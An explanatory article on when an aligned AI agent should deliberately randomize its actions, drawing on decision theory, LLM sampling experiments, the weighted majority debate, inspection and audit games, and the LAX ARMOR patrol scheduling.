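# When an aligned AI agent should deliberately randomize its actions

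## What it means for an agent to randomize

To randomize a decision is to let chance settle it, with probabilities that someone has set beforehand. Some decisions call for this, but many do not. An insurance auditor who has time to check only ten of a hundred claims has a reason to randomize. If she always checks the ten largest, claimants who notice can safely pad the eleventh, and they can exploit any other pattern they work out. A doctor choosing between two migraine drugs has no such reason if she knows that one works for 80 percent of patients and the other for 60 percent, at the same price and with the same side effects. If she flips a coin for each patient, 70 percent get relief, which is ten fewer patients in every hundred than if she always prescribed the better drug.

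The doctor is also uncertain, since she cannot tell whether the better drug will work for her patient. This uncertainty gives her no reason to randomize, because a migraine does not respond to how she prescribes the way claimants respond to how the auditor checks. Adaptive opponents are only one possible reason to randomize, and some decision theorists dispute even that one.

### Agents, policies and targets

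An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it observes, such as the auditor, a trading program, or a language model that can call software tools and act for a user. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation it can distinguish. An agent with a deterministic policy (a "pure strategy" in game theory) always takes the same action in the same situation, while one with a stochastic policy (a "mixed strategy") assigns each action a probability and draws one at random.

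The philosopher Thomas Icard gives a compact formal version. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, starts with a set A of actions, a set S of possible states of the world, and a utility U(a, s) that measures how good it is to take action a in state s. He then hands the agent a free coin, which it can flip with any bias it likes. The coin enlarges the agent's options from A to all the probability distributions over A. If the agent gives state s the probability p(s) and takes action a with probability δ(a), its expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is

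EU(δ) = Σₛ p(s) Σₐ δ(a) U(a, s).

For the doctor's coin, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, as before. It assumes, as Icard states, that the agent's choice has no causal influence on the state. This is true for the doctor but may not be for the auditor, because the number of people who pad their claims can depend on the policy they expect from her. In that case, changing δ also changes p.

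The target distribution is the set of probabilities with which an agent should choose its actions, which may differ from the probabilities with which it actually chooses them. The doctor's target distribution gives the better drug a probability of 100 percent, while the auditor's might give each claim a 10 percent chance of being audited.

The standard for what an aligned agent "ought" to do is what the people it serves and affects would endorse on reflection, including those who don't give it instructions. The insurer wants to catch fraud, but honest claimants have to put up with the checks. They might accept a 10 percent chance of being checked if it is the same for everyone, but object to a scheme that singled out certain neighborhoods, even if it caught more fraud. An agent can also be skilled at randomizing without being aligned, like a burglar who varies his nights so that the police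 cannot predict him.

### Three separate steps

Deliberate randomization involves deciding whether to randomize, choosing the probabilities, and drawing from them. The auditor first decides that random selection would work better than any fixed rule. She then chooses the probabilities. If twenty of her claims are large and eighty are small, she could check each large one with probability 30 percent and each small one with probability 5 percent, which makes ten checks on average (six large and four small). Finally, she makes a draw for each claim and abides by the result. For example, she could generate a random number between 0 and 1 and check a large claim if the number is below 0.3.

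She can get one of these right and another wrong. For example, she might work out excellent odds but then pick claims "at random" in her head, and so favor those near the top of the pile. The doctor could roll fair dice to make a decision that didn't call for randomizing.

Experimenters who test language models also have to test the steps separately, or they cannot tell which one failed. Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, isolated the decision to randomize by having a program do the random drawing. Two models play a racing game in which each has seven horses of different speeds and uses each horse once. A model that picks uniformly among its remaining horses gives its opponent no advantage. In every round, the program draws one of these horses at random for each model, which can use it or ignore the offer. A model that ignores the offers will still match some of them by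 chance, with a one in seven chance in the first round. Yang therefore scores whole sequences of choices by how much more likely they are from a model that tends to accept the offers than from one that tends to ignore them.

In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), the economist Joshua Foster tested the other two steps separately. Six models played a game in which they had to find the right probabilities themselves. They also did a task in which the prompt stated the probabilities, from 1 in 100 up to 99 in 100, so they only had to act on them. Knowing a distribution and drawing from it are different abilities. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that instruction-tuned models can describe a distribution accurately and still collapse to a single output when asked to sample from it.

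The same party doesn't have to do all three jobs. When the right distribution is known, Foster suggests that the person delegating the decision should prescribe it and supply a randomizer, a source of random numbers outside the model. The model then only has to call the randomizer and take the action that corresponds to the number it returns. This is still deliberate randomization, although most of the deliberation took place outside the model.

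### The dice inside a language model

Language models already contain something like dice. A model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each point it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

The model then draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats. T is the temperature. Suppose the model has written "The weather was cold and" and has only two possible next tokens, "overcast" with a score of 2 and "grey" with a score of 1. At temperature 1, "overcast" has a probability of 73 percent. At 0.5 it rises to 88 percent, and at 2 it falls to 62 percent. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software always takes the highest-scoring token.

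People who use commercial models often cannot adjust sampling settings such as temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that setting the temperature can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, and Anthropic rejects any non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

A model running at a temperature above zero does not necessarily randomize its decisions, because the chance operates on tokens, and many different strings of tokens can end in the same action. In the simplest version of the game in Foster's experiment, the model names one of two letters, an unseen opponent also makes a choice, and the model earns more if the two choices match. The payoffs favor neither letter. Google's Gemma 4, running at temperature 1, sampled each token of its written reasoning before answering. In all 1,440 replies, it chose whichever letter the prompt had listed first.

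Foster had reversed the order of the letters in half the prompts, so the pooled replies split evenly between the two actions, as a fair coin would. But an opponent who knew the order in each prompt could have won every round.

Raising the temperature does not solve this. The formula divides every score by the same number, so within a single choice of token, no setting can put a lower-scoring option ahead of a higher-scoring one, and very high settings push two options towards fifty-fifty whatever the target is. Foster saw this drift towards one half, which happened to be correct for one of the two players but wrong for the other in the versions of the game with uneven payoffs. Token sampling could in principle randomize the auditor's choice correctly if a model's scores for "check" and "skip" came out at exactly 30 and 70 percent because those were the right odds, but temperature does nothing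 to bring that about.

Some variation in a model's output does not come from random sampling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different texts. The texts differed because the server handles requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the server. A different batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes how it rounds them. The texts first diverged at the 103rd token, where 992 of them put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". When the lab made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

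Such accidents can sometimes change the substance of an answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, small rounding differences early on can grow into different chains of thought and affect accuracy. An agent whose choice flips for that reason has varied its behavior, but nobody chose the frequency of the flips, which depends on server load and hardware.

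### Random, or only unpredictable

Instead of rolling dice, the auditor could run each claim number through a secret formula and check the claims whose results fall below some threshold. Her choices would follow a fixed rule but look random to the claimants.

Most computer randomness works this way. A program starts from a number, the seed, and calculates a sequence that looks random. Software for running language models can give users access to the seed. For example, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a setting that makes a model's output repeatable even when the temperature is above zero. Anyone with the same seed, model and prompt can reproduce the "random" draw.

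The watermark that Anthropic puts in Claude's text uses the same fact. Ordinarily, a random number decides between nearly tied words such as "overcast" and "grey". With the watermark, a secret key combined with the preceding few words decides instead. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi in place of a die. The moves are as good as random to the players, but someone who knows pi and has a record of the game can work out afterwards that its digits produced them.

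Poker is the clearest example of how far unpredictability alone can get an agent. *On the normative status of mixed strategies* (Zollman, 2020) goes through a simplified game that Richard Bellman and David Blackwell analyzed in 1949. One player, the responder, has a face-up card with a number y between 0 and 1. The other, the bettor, has a hidden card x, equally likely to be any number in that range. The higher card wins if the cards are compared. Each player has put in a dollar, and the bettor may bet two more. The responder must then match the bet or fold. With a winning card, the bettor should bet. With a losing card, if y is at least 1/3, the best mixed strategy is to bluff with probability (1 − y) / (2y). When y is 0.5, the bettor bluffs half the time with a losing card.

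The bettor could flip a coin on each losing hand to decide whether to bluff. Or he could bluff when his card is below 0.25 and check when it is between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the second policy, his card determines what he does. But because the deal is random and the responder cannot see the card, the responder faces the same odds of a bluff either way.

Zollman therefore reserves the term "mixed strategy" for an agent who chooses to be less certain of her own action than she could be, which includes the coin-flipping bettor but not the other one. The distinction may not matter in practice to an agent who only wants to keep an opponent guessing, but it changes what can go wrong. If the auditor uses a secret rule, anyone who steals it or infers it from enough past checks can predict every future check. If she rolls dice, there is no such rule to steal, but the method still fails if claimants can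 see the result before filing.

The properties a source of randomness needs depend on its use. Icard points out that fooling an adversary requires unpredictability, whereas assigning patients in a drug trial requires a lack of correlation with the patients' traits. Checking whether a clock's second hand is on an odd or even number is enough for some tasks, but cryptography requires a much stronger source of randomness.

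### One draw and many

A single action reveals very little about the policy behind it. If the auditor checks claim 17, she may have selected it at random with a 5 percent chance, or she may check claim 17 every month. An observer would have to see many of her selections to estimate the probabilities.

Sometimes the value also depends on the overall pattern of actions. Icard imagines a driver on empty roads who will meet 35 stop signs. At each sign there is a one in ten chance that a patrol officer is watching, and a ticket for not stopping costs 20 units. Stopping wears out the car at a compounding rate, so K stops cost 1.1 to the power K. With one sign, the driver should stop. With 35, the best plan is to stop at 32 and skip any three. A driver who cannot remember earlier signs can come close by skipping each with probability 0.1, which costs 27.4 units on average, compared with 27.1 for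 the best plan and 28.1 for always stopping.

The same overall pattern can come from a population in which nobody randomizes. Zollman discusses a bar that is pleasant only when it is neither packed nor empty. Suppose the right crowd is sixty people out of a hundred. The bar will get that crowd if sixty people always go and the other forty never do. If each of the hundred instead goes with probability 60 percent, attendance will still be about sixty, though it will typically vary by about five either way.

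This matters for AI because one model may be running in thousands of conversations at once. If a hundred copies get the same prompt and follow the same deterministic policy, they all go to the bar or all stay home. The same thing happens if they follow a stochastic policy with a shared seed, even though each copy, taken alone, has a 60 percent chance of going. For the right number to go, the copies need independent draws or some way to tell themselves apart. Copies of one model may also share biases, and Foster warns that an opponent who has learned one copy's habits may be able to use them against the others.

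## The case that a rational agent never needs to randomize

In Bayesian decision theory, the standard account of rational choice, an agent assigns a probability to every state the world might be in (its prior), updates those probabilities as evidence arrives, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Such an agent never gains by choosing at random, and doing so lowers its expected utility unless the options it randomizes between are exactly tied for best.

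### A mixture is only an average

Even with a biased coin, the doctor with two migraine drugs could not do better than by always prescribing the better drug. If her coin picked that drug with probability r, 60 + 20r percent of her patients would get relief, which is highest when r is 1 and she always prescribes it. The same holds for any number of actions, because the expected utility of a mixture is a weighted average of the expected utilities of the actions in it, and an average cannot be higher than the highest number in it.

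If both drugs worked for 80 percent of patients, any coin, however biased, would give the same result, so the doctor could flip one but would have no reason to. Philosophers tell of a donkey that starves between two identical piles of hay because it cannot find a reason to prefer either. Zollman points out that allowing the donkey to flip a coin makes its problem worse, because it then has to choose among infinitely many equally good coins as well as two equally good piles.

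Icard gives a more general condition, which also covers agents that judge their options by something other than expected utility. Let V be any function that assigns a value to each mixture of actions. V is convex if, for any two mixtures δ₁ and δ₂ and any r between 0 and 1,

V(rδ₁ + (1 − r)δ₂) ≤ rV(δ₁) + (1 − r)V(δ₂).

V is convex if a blend of two policies is never worth more than the average of their separate values. Every stochastic policy is a blend of deterministic ones, so if V is convex, none can beat the best deterministic policy in the blend. Expected utility is the borderline case, where the blend is worth exactly that average. If each coin toss carried a small fee, V would still be convex and the agent would have an extra reason not to toss. Anyone who thinks randomizing can be strictly better therefore has to explain why V is not convex.

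People randomize in games, in experiments and when learning by trial and error, but Bayesians argue that a rational agent doesn't need to in any of these cases. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who thinks her opponent is equally likely to play each move can expect to do equally well with any move. If she instead thinks her opponent plays rock 36 percent of the time and the other two moves 32 percent each, she should expect to win 36 percent of rounds and lose 32 percent by always playing paper. If she chose her moves uniformly at random, she would expect to win and lose equally often.

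If an experimenter with four patients is certain that only one trait could affect their recovery, and that exactly two of them have it, she should put one of those two in each group. Choosing two patients for treatment at random would put both in the same group one time in three. A diner who wants to learn what a restaurant does well might order at random now and then, but he would have no need to if he could foresee every possible sequence of orders and how likely he was to enjoy each dish. He would just follow the best sequence.

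The physicist E. T. Jaynes turned this into a general rule that for any randomized way of doing something, there is a nonrandomized way that gets better results from the same data but takes more thought. Critics of the Bayesian argument mostly accept its mathematics and focus on the extra thought that the nonrandomized method requires.

### The weighted majority dispute

If Jaynes was right, any proof that a randomized method does better than a deterministic one should have something odd about it. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2008) examined one such proof in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* to look for it.

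The algorithm combines advice from n experts who answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a photo of a forest contains a camouflaged tank. Each expert starts with a weight of 1. In every round, the algorithm gives the answer whose supporters have more total weight, then halves the weight of every expert who was wrong.

Suppose the best expert makes m mistakes. Its weight is then (1/2)^m, and the total weight of all the experts must be at least that much. Whenever the algorithm makes a mistake, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong answer, so the halving removes at least a quarter of the total. After M mistakes, the total is at most n(3/4)^M. Putting the two together gives (1/2)^m ≤ n(3/4)^M, and solving for M gives

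M ≤ 2.41(m + log₂ n).

The randomized version answers "yes" with a probability equal to the share of the weight behind "yes". If a share Fᵢ of the weight is wrong in round i, the algorithm errs with probability Fᵢ, and the total weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − Fᵢ/2. The expected number of mistakes is the sum of all the Fᵢ. The total still cannot fall below (1/2)^m, so (1/2)^m ≤ n × Πᵢ(1 − Fᵢ/2). Taking logarithms, and using the fact that −ln(1 − x) is at least x, gives

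expected M ≤ 1.39m + 2 ln n.

With 16 experts, the best of whom makes 10 mistakes, the deterministic algorithm always makes at most 33 mistakes, while the randomized one makes at most 19.4 on average.

Yudkowsky found this suspicious. If 70 percent of the cards in a deck are blue, someone who always bets on blue is right 70 percent of the time, but betting on blue 70 percent of the time and on red otherwise is right only 58 percent of the time. The randomized algorithm bets the second way, and this doesn't help it learn, because its weights change in the same way whatever it answers.

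His explanation is that both formulas describe the worst case. The deterministic algorithm does worst when slightly more than half of the weight is on experts who are wrong whenever it errs, and no expert is wrong when it is right, because it then learns as little as possible from each round. In a round where 51 percent of the weight is on experts who are wrong, the deterministic algorithm is certain to err, while the randomized one has only a 51 percent chance of erring. But such data would have to come from something like an opponent who knows the exact weights and picks each question to do the most damage.

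The proof for the randomized version also assumes that this opponent cannot see the random numbers. Yudkowsky imagines giving the opponent a copy of them in advance. The algorithm would make the same guesses as before, but the better bound would no longer hold, so the gain comes from keeping the numbers secret and not from better prediction. Besides, a tighter upper bound on mistakes doesn't show that an algorithm makes fewer of them. One method might have a proven bound of 1,000 errors and another a bound of 100, when both actually make 8.

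Yudkowsky predicted that the deterministic version would do better on ordinary problems if some experts beat chance. One reader simulated experts with independent errors and reported that the randomized version did worse on average, though both versions stayed far below their limits. This is only one informal test under favorable conditions, but it fits the prediction.

He made an exception for opponents who are smarter than the agent and know how it makes its choices. Against such an opponent, choosing at random in rock-paper-scissors wins a third of the time, and any method the opponent can predict does worse. He accepted that cryptographers need strong sources of randomness for the same reason.

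### How much thought the alternative takes

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson agreed that randomness never helps if the probabilities of the inputs are fixed, but said that it can help a great deal if they are not. In one of his examples, a program receives a string of bits, exactly a quarter of which are 1s. The 1s are either all in the left half or all in the right half, and the program has to find out which. If the string has a million bits, a deterministic program may need to check 250,001 of them, because someone who knows the order in which it checks can make the first 250,000 all 0s. A program that checks random positions needs four checks on average, because each check has a one in four chance of finding a 1, and a single 1 is enough to know the answer for certain.

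Some readers objected that this compares the worst case for one program with an average for the other. If the strings themselves were random, a program that alternated between the halves in a fixed order would also finish quickly on average. Aaronson answered that programmers use worst-case analysis because they don't claim to know which inputs they will get, not because they think someone is choosing inputs to thwart them. Yudkowsky maintained that once you know the probabilities, you should use them. Aaronson replied that knowing them is an enormous assumption.

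A worst case can also arise without a malicious opponent. Quicksort, a common sorting method, repeatedly splits a list around one of its items. If it always splits around the first item, it is slowest on lists that are already in order, and people often sort such lists. Picking the item at random avoids the problem, and nobody has to work out which lists people are likely to sort.

Steinhardt (2014), in *The Power of Noise*, called the averaging argument "pretty iron-clad" but concluded that people should sometimes stop trying to be full Bayesians. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who keeps losing can stop the losses by playing at random, and this helps against any opponent who is better than she is, not only a superintelligent one. Steinhardt also points out that engineers want to reuse software parts in many settings. If a part works well only when its inputs follow a certain probability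 distribution, nobody can check that requirement from a single input, and every part that feeds into it has to meet the same requirement. A part that works on any input avoids these problems, and engineers often build one by randomizing.

In another of his examples, a seller values an item at $800, and a buyer values it at $1,000 but has only $500. They can still trade if the buyer pays $450 for a 50 percent chance of getting the item, which leaves each of them $50 better off on average. This does not contradict the averaging argument, because randomizing helps by changing what the buyer will accept. The seller would do best to take the $450 and keep the item, but no buyer would agree to that.

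Computer scientists formalize the question of whether randomness is ever necessary by asking whether two classes of problems, P and BPP, are the same. P contains the problems that a deterministic program can solve in a reasonable time, meaning one that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. BPP contains the problems that a program can solve in a reasonable time if it may flip coins and have a tiny chance of error. Most researchers expect the two classes to be the same, which would mean that coin flips are never needed to solve a problem in a reasonable time. Steinhardt argues that if randomness were useless for simple reasons, it would be easy to prove that the classes are the same, but decades of work have not produced a proof.

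Recent results have removed randomness from other kinds of computation. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists the results that OpenAI released in October 2026, including a full derandomization of programs that use very little memory (an amount that grows with the logarithm of the input's length). *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) adds that a proof followed in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in June five computer scientists solved a problem open since the 1980s. They showed how to pair off two groups of people with willing partners very quickly on many processors without using random numbers.

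These results fit what Jaynes said, since a nonrandomized method existed in each case but took decades to find. An agent that has to act today cannot wait for a proof, so Icard's advice is to take whichever option looks best when time runs out, even if that option is a coin flip. A soccer player taking a penalty has no time to work out which way the goalkeeper will dive, but choosing a side at random guarantees him at least an even chance of sending the ball away from the dive. A Bayesian can accept this as a sensible shortcut while still believing that more thought would have found something at least as good.

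### Regret after the draw

Zollman raises a different objection, which applies even when thinking takes no time or effort. Suppose an agent strictly prefers a mixture to one of the actions in it, and a coin flip then selects that action. The agent considers itself worse off than before the flip and would like to flip again.

He illustrates this with a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which an agent can give extra weight to good or bad outcomes according to its attitude to risk. To value a gamble, the agent starts with the worst outcome. For each step up to the next-best outcome, it adds the size of the step multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this gives the ordinary expected utility. Zollman's agent has r(p) = √p, which makes long shots look more attractive. It can choose between two gambles:

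- Gamble A gains 2 with probability 90 percent and loses 10 otherwise. Its value is −10 + 12√0.9 = 1.38.
- Gamble B gains 10 with probability 10 percent and loses 2 otherwise. Its value is −2 + 12√0.1 = 1.79.

The agent's favorite option is to take A with probability 0.517 and B otherwise, which is worth about 2.42. If the draw selects B, which is worth 1.79, the agent would rather draw again. If it selects A, which is worth 1.38, the agent wishes it had chosen B. The agent has learned only which gamble it is taking, and it would have preferred not to know. In classical decision theory, by contrast, an agent never gives up value to avoid free information, and it flips a coin only between options it considers equally good, so it has no reason to regret the result.

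The objection is weaker when the coin flip works by influencing somebody else. Zollman imagines an acquaintance who offers him a large cookie and a small one. The acquaintance will think him greedy if he takes the large one and falsely modest if he takes the small one, but will approve if he flips a coin. Once the coin has landed, he is happy with either cookie because the acquaintance already approves. But he would do better if he could pretend to flip the coin and take the large cookie. He benefits from the impression the flip makes, not from his own uncertainty about which cookie he will get.

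### Unpredictable without a coin

This suggests that even an agent with opponents does not need to randomize, as long as it has information that they cannot see. The bettor described earlier relies on his hidden card, bluffing only when it is below 0.25. Bellman and Blackwell had expected good poker to require mixed strategies. In *On Games Involving Bluffing* (1950), they wrote of their "considerable surprise" at finding solutions in which neither player randomizes.

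In one of their games, unlike the bettor's, both cards are hidden and the first player has to fold if she does not bet. If she bets an amount a, the second player either folds or matches it. In the solution, the first player bets if her card is at least (a/(a + 2))², and the second matches if his card is at least a/(a + 2).

If the bet is $2, she bets on any card from 0.25 upwards and he matches with any card from 0.5 upwards. A third of her bets are on cards between 0.25 and 0.5, and these are pure bluffs, since they lose whenever he matches. If the second player holds exactly 0.5 and matches, he wins $3 a third of the time and loses $3 the rest of the time, for an average loss of $1. He would also lose $1 by folding, so he cannot gain by changing his strategy. She gets all the benefit of bluffing at random, even though her card determines every decision.

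Bellman and Blackwell could not prove that every game of this type has such a solution. But they showed that, under mild assumptions, a deterministic strategy can come as close as desired to the results of any mixed one, because the random deal supplies the randomness that a coin flip would otherwise provide.

The economist John Harsanyi extended the idea to games without cards. His purification theorem covers games in which each player's payoffs vary slightly for reasons that only that player knows, such as a passing mood. In Zollman's illustration, Ann and Bob each put down a coin. Ann wins one unit from Bob if the coins match, and Bob wins one from Ann if they don't. Each also has a private taste for showing heads, which is equally likely to have any value in a certain range.

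Suppose tastes range from −0.1 to 0.2 units. In equilibrium, Ann shows heads if her taste for it is at least 0.046, and Bob does so if his is at least 0.053. Neither randomizes, and each strictly prefers the side they show, except exactly at the cutoff. But neither knows the other's taste, so Bob sees about a 51 percent chance that Ann will show heads, and Ann sees about a 49 percent chance that Bob will. If the range is ten times narrower, both chances are within about 0.1 percentage points of one half, the probability with which each player shows heads in the equilibrium of the game without private tastes.

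Many game theorists now interpret mixed strategies this way. Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger, whom Zollman quotes, describe a view on which "players do not randomize; each player chooses some definite action". The probabilities describe what the other players believe about that choice. Chance still plays a part, but it comes from the cards dealt or the players' moods. An agent whose opponent can see everything it bases its decisions on has no hidden information to use, so it would need a new source of randomness, such as a coin flip.

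### What the argument assumes

L. J. Savage, one of the founders of Bayesian decision theory, wrote that "the need for randomization presumably lies in the imperfection of actual people". More exactly, the averaging argument depends on four assumptions, and every argument for strictly preferring to randomize drops at least one of them.

**The agent has a usable prior.** It must be able to assign sensible probabilities to the states and calculate with them. Icard notes that even with a good prior, finding the best plan for a long series of decisions can be computationally intractable. Those who recommend randomizing because the agent may be wrong drop this assumption. For example, an agent that has only a range of probabilities, and judges each option by its worst expected utility within that range, can strictly prefer flipping a coin to choosing any option outright.

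**Payoffs depend only on the act taken.** The utility U(a, s) must not depend on how the agent chose a, and the choice must not affect the state s. This condition fails when an opponent can predict or respond to the agent's policy, which is why a player who wants the best guaranteed result may need to randomize. It can also fail in a medical trial, as in Zollman's example of a researcher, Ann, whose reader, Bob, suspects her of putting the healthier patients in the group that gets her favored treatment. If Ann assigns patients at random, Bob may believe her results, though he might have rejected them if she had chosen the same assignment herself.

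**The agent has enough memory.** It must be able to carry out the best deterministic plan, which may require remembering what it has already done. In simple settings, Kuhn's theorem guarantees that a lottery over deterministic programs can reproduce the behavior of any randomizing program, so at least one program in the lottery does as well or better. Icard shows that this guarantee fails when programs have a fixed amount of memory, because the deterministic program that would do as well may need more. Identical copies of an agent have a similar problem if they cannot tell themselves apart.

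**Value is linear in probability.** A policy must be worth exactly the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Buchak's theory explicitly drops this assumption. So does anyone who cares about the probabilities themselves as well as the result of each draw, such as someone who thinks that two patients should have equal chances of getting the only available kidney, or that a model's answers should reflect the range of opinions in a population.

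## Randomizing against someone who can predict or respond

The averaging argument treats the state of the world as fixed while the agent chooses, but another player's actions may depend on the agent's policy. If Bob can work out what Ann tends to do, changing her policy also changes what he does, so a mixture can be worth more to her than always taking any one of the actions in it.

### Matching pennies

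Now suppose Ann and Bob play the coin game without private tastes. Ann wins one unit from Bob if their coins match and loses one if they don't. If she shows heads with probability p, Bob wins 1 − 2p on average by showing heads and 2p − 1 by showing tails.

If Bob knows p, the probability that Ann shows heads, he will choose the side with the better expected payoff, and Ann will lose |2p − 1| per round on average. If she always shows heads, he shows tails and wins a unit every round. If she shows heads 75 percent of the time, he still shows tails and wins half a unit per round on average. His expected gain is zero only when p = 1/2. By the same calculation, Bob should show heads half the time if Ann can predict him.

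If both players flip fair coins, they are therefore in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only their own strategy. The game has no other equilibrium. If both players make definite choices, one of them loses and would have won by showing the other side.

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved a general result about such games. Let V(x, y) be Ann's average winnings when she uses the mixed strategy x and Bob uses y. The minimax theorem states that if each player has finitely many actions,

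maxₓ min_y V(x, y) = min_y maxₓ V(x, y).

The left side is the most Ann can secure if Bob learns her strategy before choosing his, and the right side is what she can get if she learns his first. In matching pennies with only deterministic strategies, these are −1 and +1, so whoever learns the other's strategy before choosing wins. With mixed strategies both are 0, so Ann's expected payoff is no lower if Bob learns her strategy first.

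If Ann plays her half of the equilibrium, no opponent can push her average payoff below the value of the game, though she may still lose ten rounds in a row. This guarantee holds only if Bob cannot see the result of her coin flip before he moves. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) makes this point about a defender who monitors a random selection of network connections. Randomizing can help the defender if the attacker knows only the odds, but if he also learns which connections were selected, the averaging argument applies again.

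### How often to check

The insurance auditor can set her odds by the same reasoning. Suppose that padding a claim gains the claimant 1 unit if she doesn't check it and costs him 9 if she does. If she checks each claim with probability q, padding is worth

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 9 = 1 − 10q.

If she checks a random 10 percent of claims, padding gains the claimant nothing on average, and at any higher rate it loses him money. If she instead checks every tenth claim, she does the same amount of work, but padding costs him 9 on the tenth claim and gains him 1 on each of the other nine. A claimant who knows the order can pad only those nine, and she will never catch him.

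Claims that offer more to gain from padding need higher audit rates. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) defines the value of a false report as its payment minus the product of the audit probability and the penalty. In the example above, the penalty is 10, because the claimant gives back the 1 he gained and loses 9 more. If padding a large claim gains 3 and padding a small one gains 0.5, with the same penalty, then audit rates of 30 percent and 5 percent make padding worthless. The auditor used these rates earlier for her twenty large and eighty small claims.

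Das and colleagues mention that Virginia charges toll evaders the unpaid amount plus a fee of up to $100. By the same formula, checking one driver in 21 at random would be enough for a $5 toll and the full fee.

None of these rates depends on what a check costs the auditor. Her costs determine how often claimants pad. Say a check costs her 0.2 units, and a padded claim costs her 1 if she misses it and nothing extra if she catches it. Checking is then worthwhile only if at least 20 percent of claims are padded. If fewer were, she would stop checking and claimants would gain by padding. If more were, she would check every claim and they would stop padding. In equilibrium she checks 10 percent of claims and claimants pad 20 percent. Each side's probabilities leave the *other* side indifferent between its two actions.

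If the insurer raises the penalty until getting caught costs 19 instead of 9, the auditor's rate falls to 5 percent, but claimants still pad 20 percent of claims. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, reached the same conclusion about crime by treating it as a game between criminals and the police. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) replied that changing a player's own payoffs leaves that player's equilibrium behavior unchanged only in some cases.

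The penalty matters if, for example, the auditor has time to check only 4 percent of claims. With a loss of 9 for getting caught, claimants still gain on average by padding, so everyone does it. If the loss rises to 30, the checking rate she needs drops to about 3 percent, which is within her limit, and padding falls to 20 percent of claims.

### Announcing the odds

Claimants still pad in this equilibrium because the auditor decides each time whether a check is worthwhile. She does much better if she can commit to a checking rate in advance. If she publishes a rate just above 10 percent and claimants believe she will keep to it, padding loses money on average, so nobody pads. Her only expense is then the checks themselves, about 0.02 units per claim, compared with a loss of 0.2 without commitment. The claimants are no worse off, since they average roughly zero in both cases.

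Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. A leader commits to a strategy, and a follower who knows the strategy responds to it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that the inspector gains by committing first in inspection games where it prefers honesty to cheating at the equilibrium rate. The inspector commits to essentially the same odds of inspecting as it would use without commitment, and the other player stops cheating.

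The promise is hard to keep because, once everyone is honest, each randomly selected check wastes 0.2 units and the auditor would rather skip it. If claimants suspect that she will, the arrangement stops working. Von Stengel therefore imagines a roulette wheel whose odds outsiders can verify.

Disclosing the odds of an audit is different from disclosing which reports will be audited. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that files twelve reports with a regulator, which audits four of them. A company that knew which four could report honestly on those and overstate its figures by five percentage points on the rest without ever being caught. Picking the four at random made no difference if the regulator disclosed which ones it had picked. When the regulator kept the selection private, in all 30 runs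 it caught a company that overstated every report, usually by the third report. A company that guessed at the schedule lasted slightly longer, but the regulator caught it in every run too.

The simulation contains no payoffs, so it cannot show what a profit-seeking company would do under a secret schedule. It does show one kind of cheating that random timing cannot catch. When a company based its reports on 100 cases instead of 1,000, the margin of error grew from about 3 points to about 10. The company's five-point overstatement then fell within the margin, so the random schedule never exposed it.

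A claimant who can watch the checks also gains an advantage. Von Stengel studies an inspector with a limited number of inspections. Suppose she has one inspection to use over two weeks, with the same gain of 1 and loss of 9. If the claimant cannot see whether she has used it, she can deter cheating completely by tossing a coin to choose the week. If he can see, an inspection in the first week leaves him free to cheat in the second. Let q be the chance that she inspects in the first week. His expected gain is 1 − 10q if he cheats in the first week and q if he waits. These are equal when q is 1/11, so she should save the inspection for the second week with probability 10/11. Even then, he gains 1/11 on average.

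One reason to tell an adversary the odds is that people respond to the rate they believe in, as *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) points out. If claimants think the auditor checks 5 percent of claims when she really checks 10, padding looks profitable and they will pad. *Audit Games* (2013) adds an argument from computer security, where engineers want a system to stay secure even if everyone knows how it works. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) says its attackers probably could not work out the defender's odds by surveillance, but assumes they know them because planning for a weaker attacker is riskier. In a zero-sum game this assumption is unnecessary, since the minimax strategy is the same whether or not the attacker knows the odds.

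### The Los Angeles airport patrols

Los Angeles International Airport put these ideas into practice in August 2007. The airport police had too few officers to cover every road into the airport, and they had been alternating their checkpoints, a pattern that a patient observer could learn. They switched to scheduling them with a program called ARMOR, which from November 2007 also scheduled dog patrols in the terminals. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain et al., 2009) describes the program in detail.

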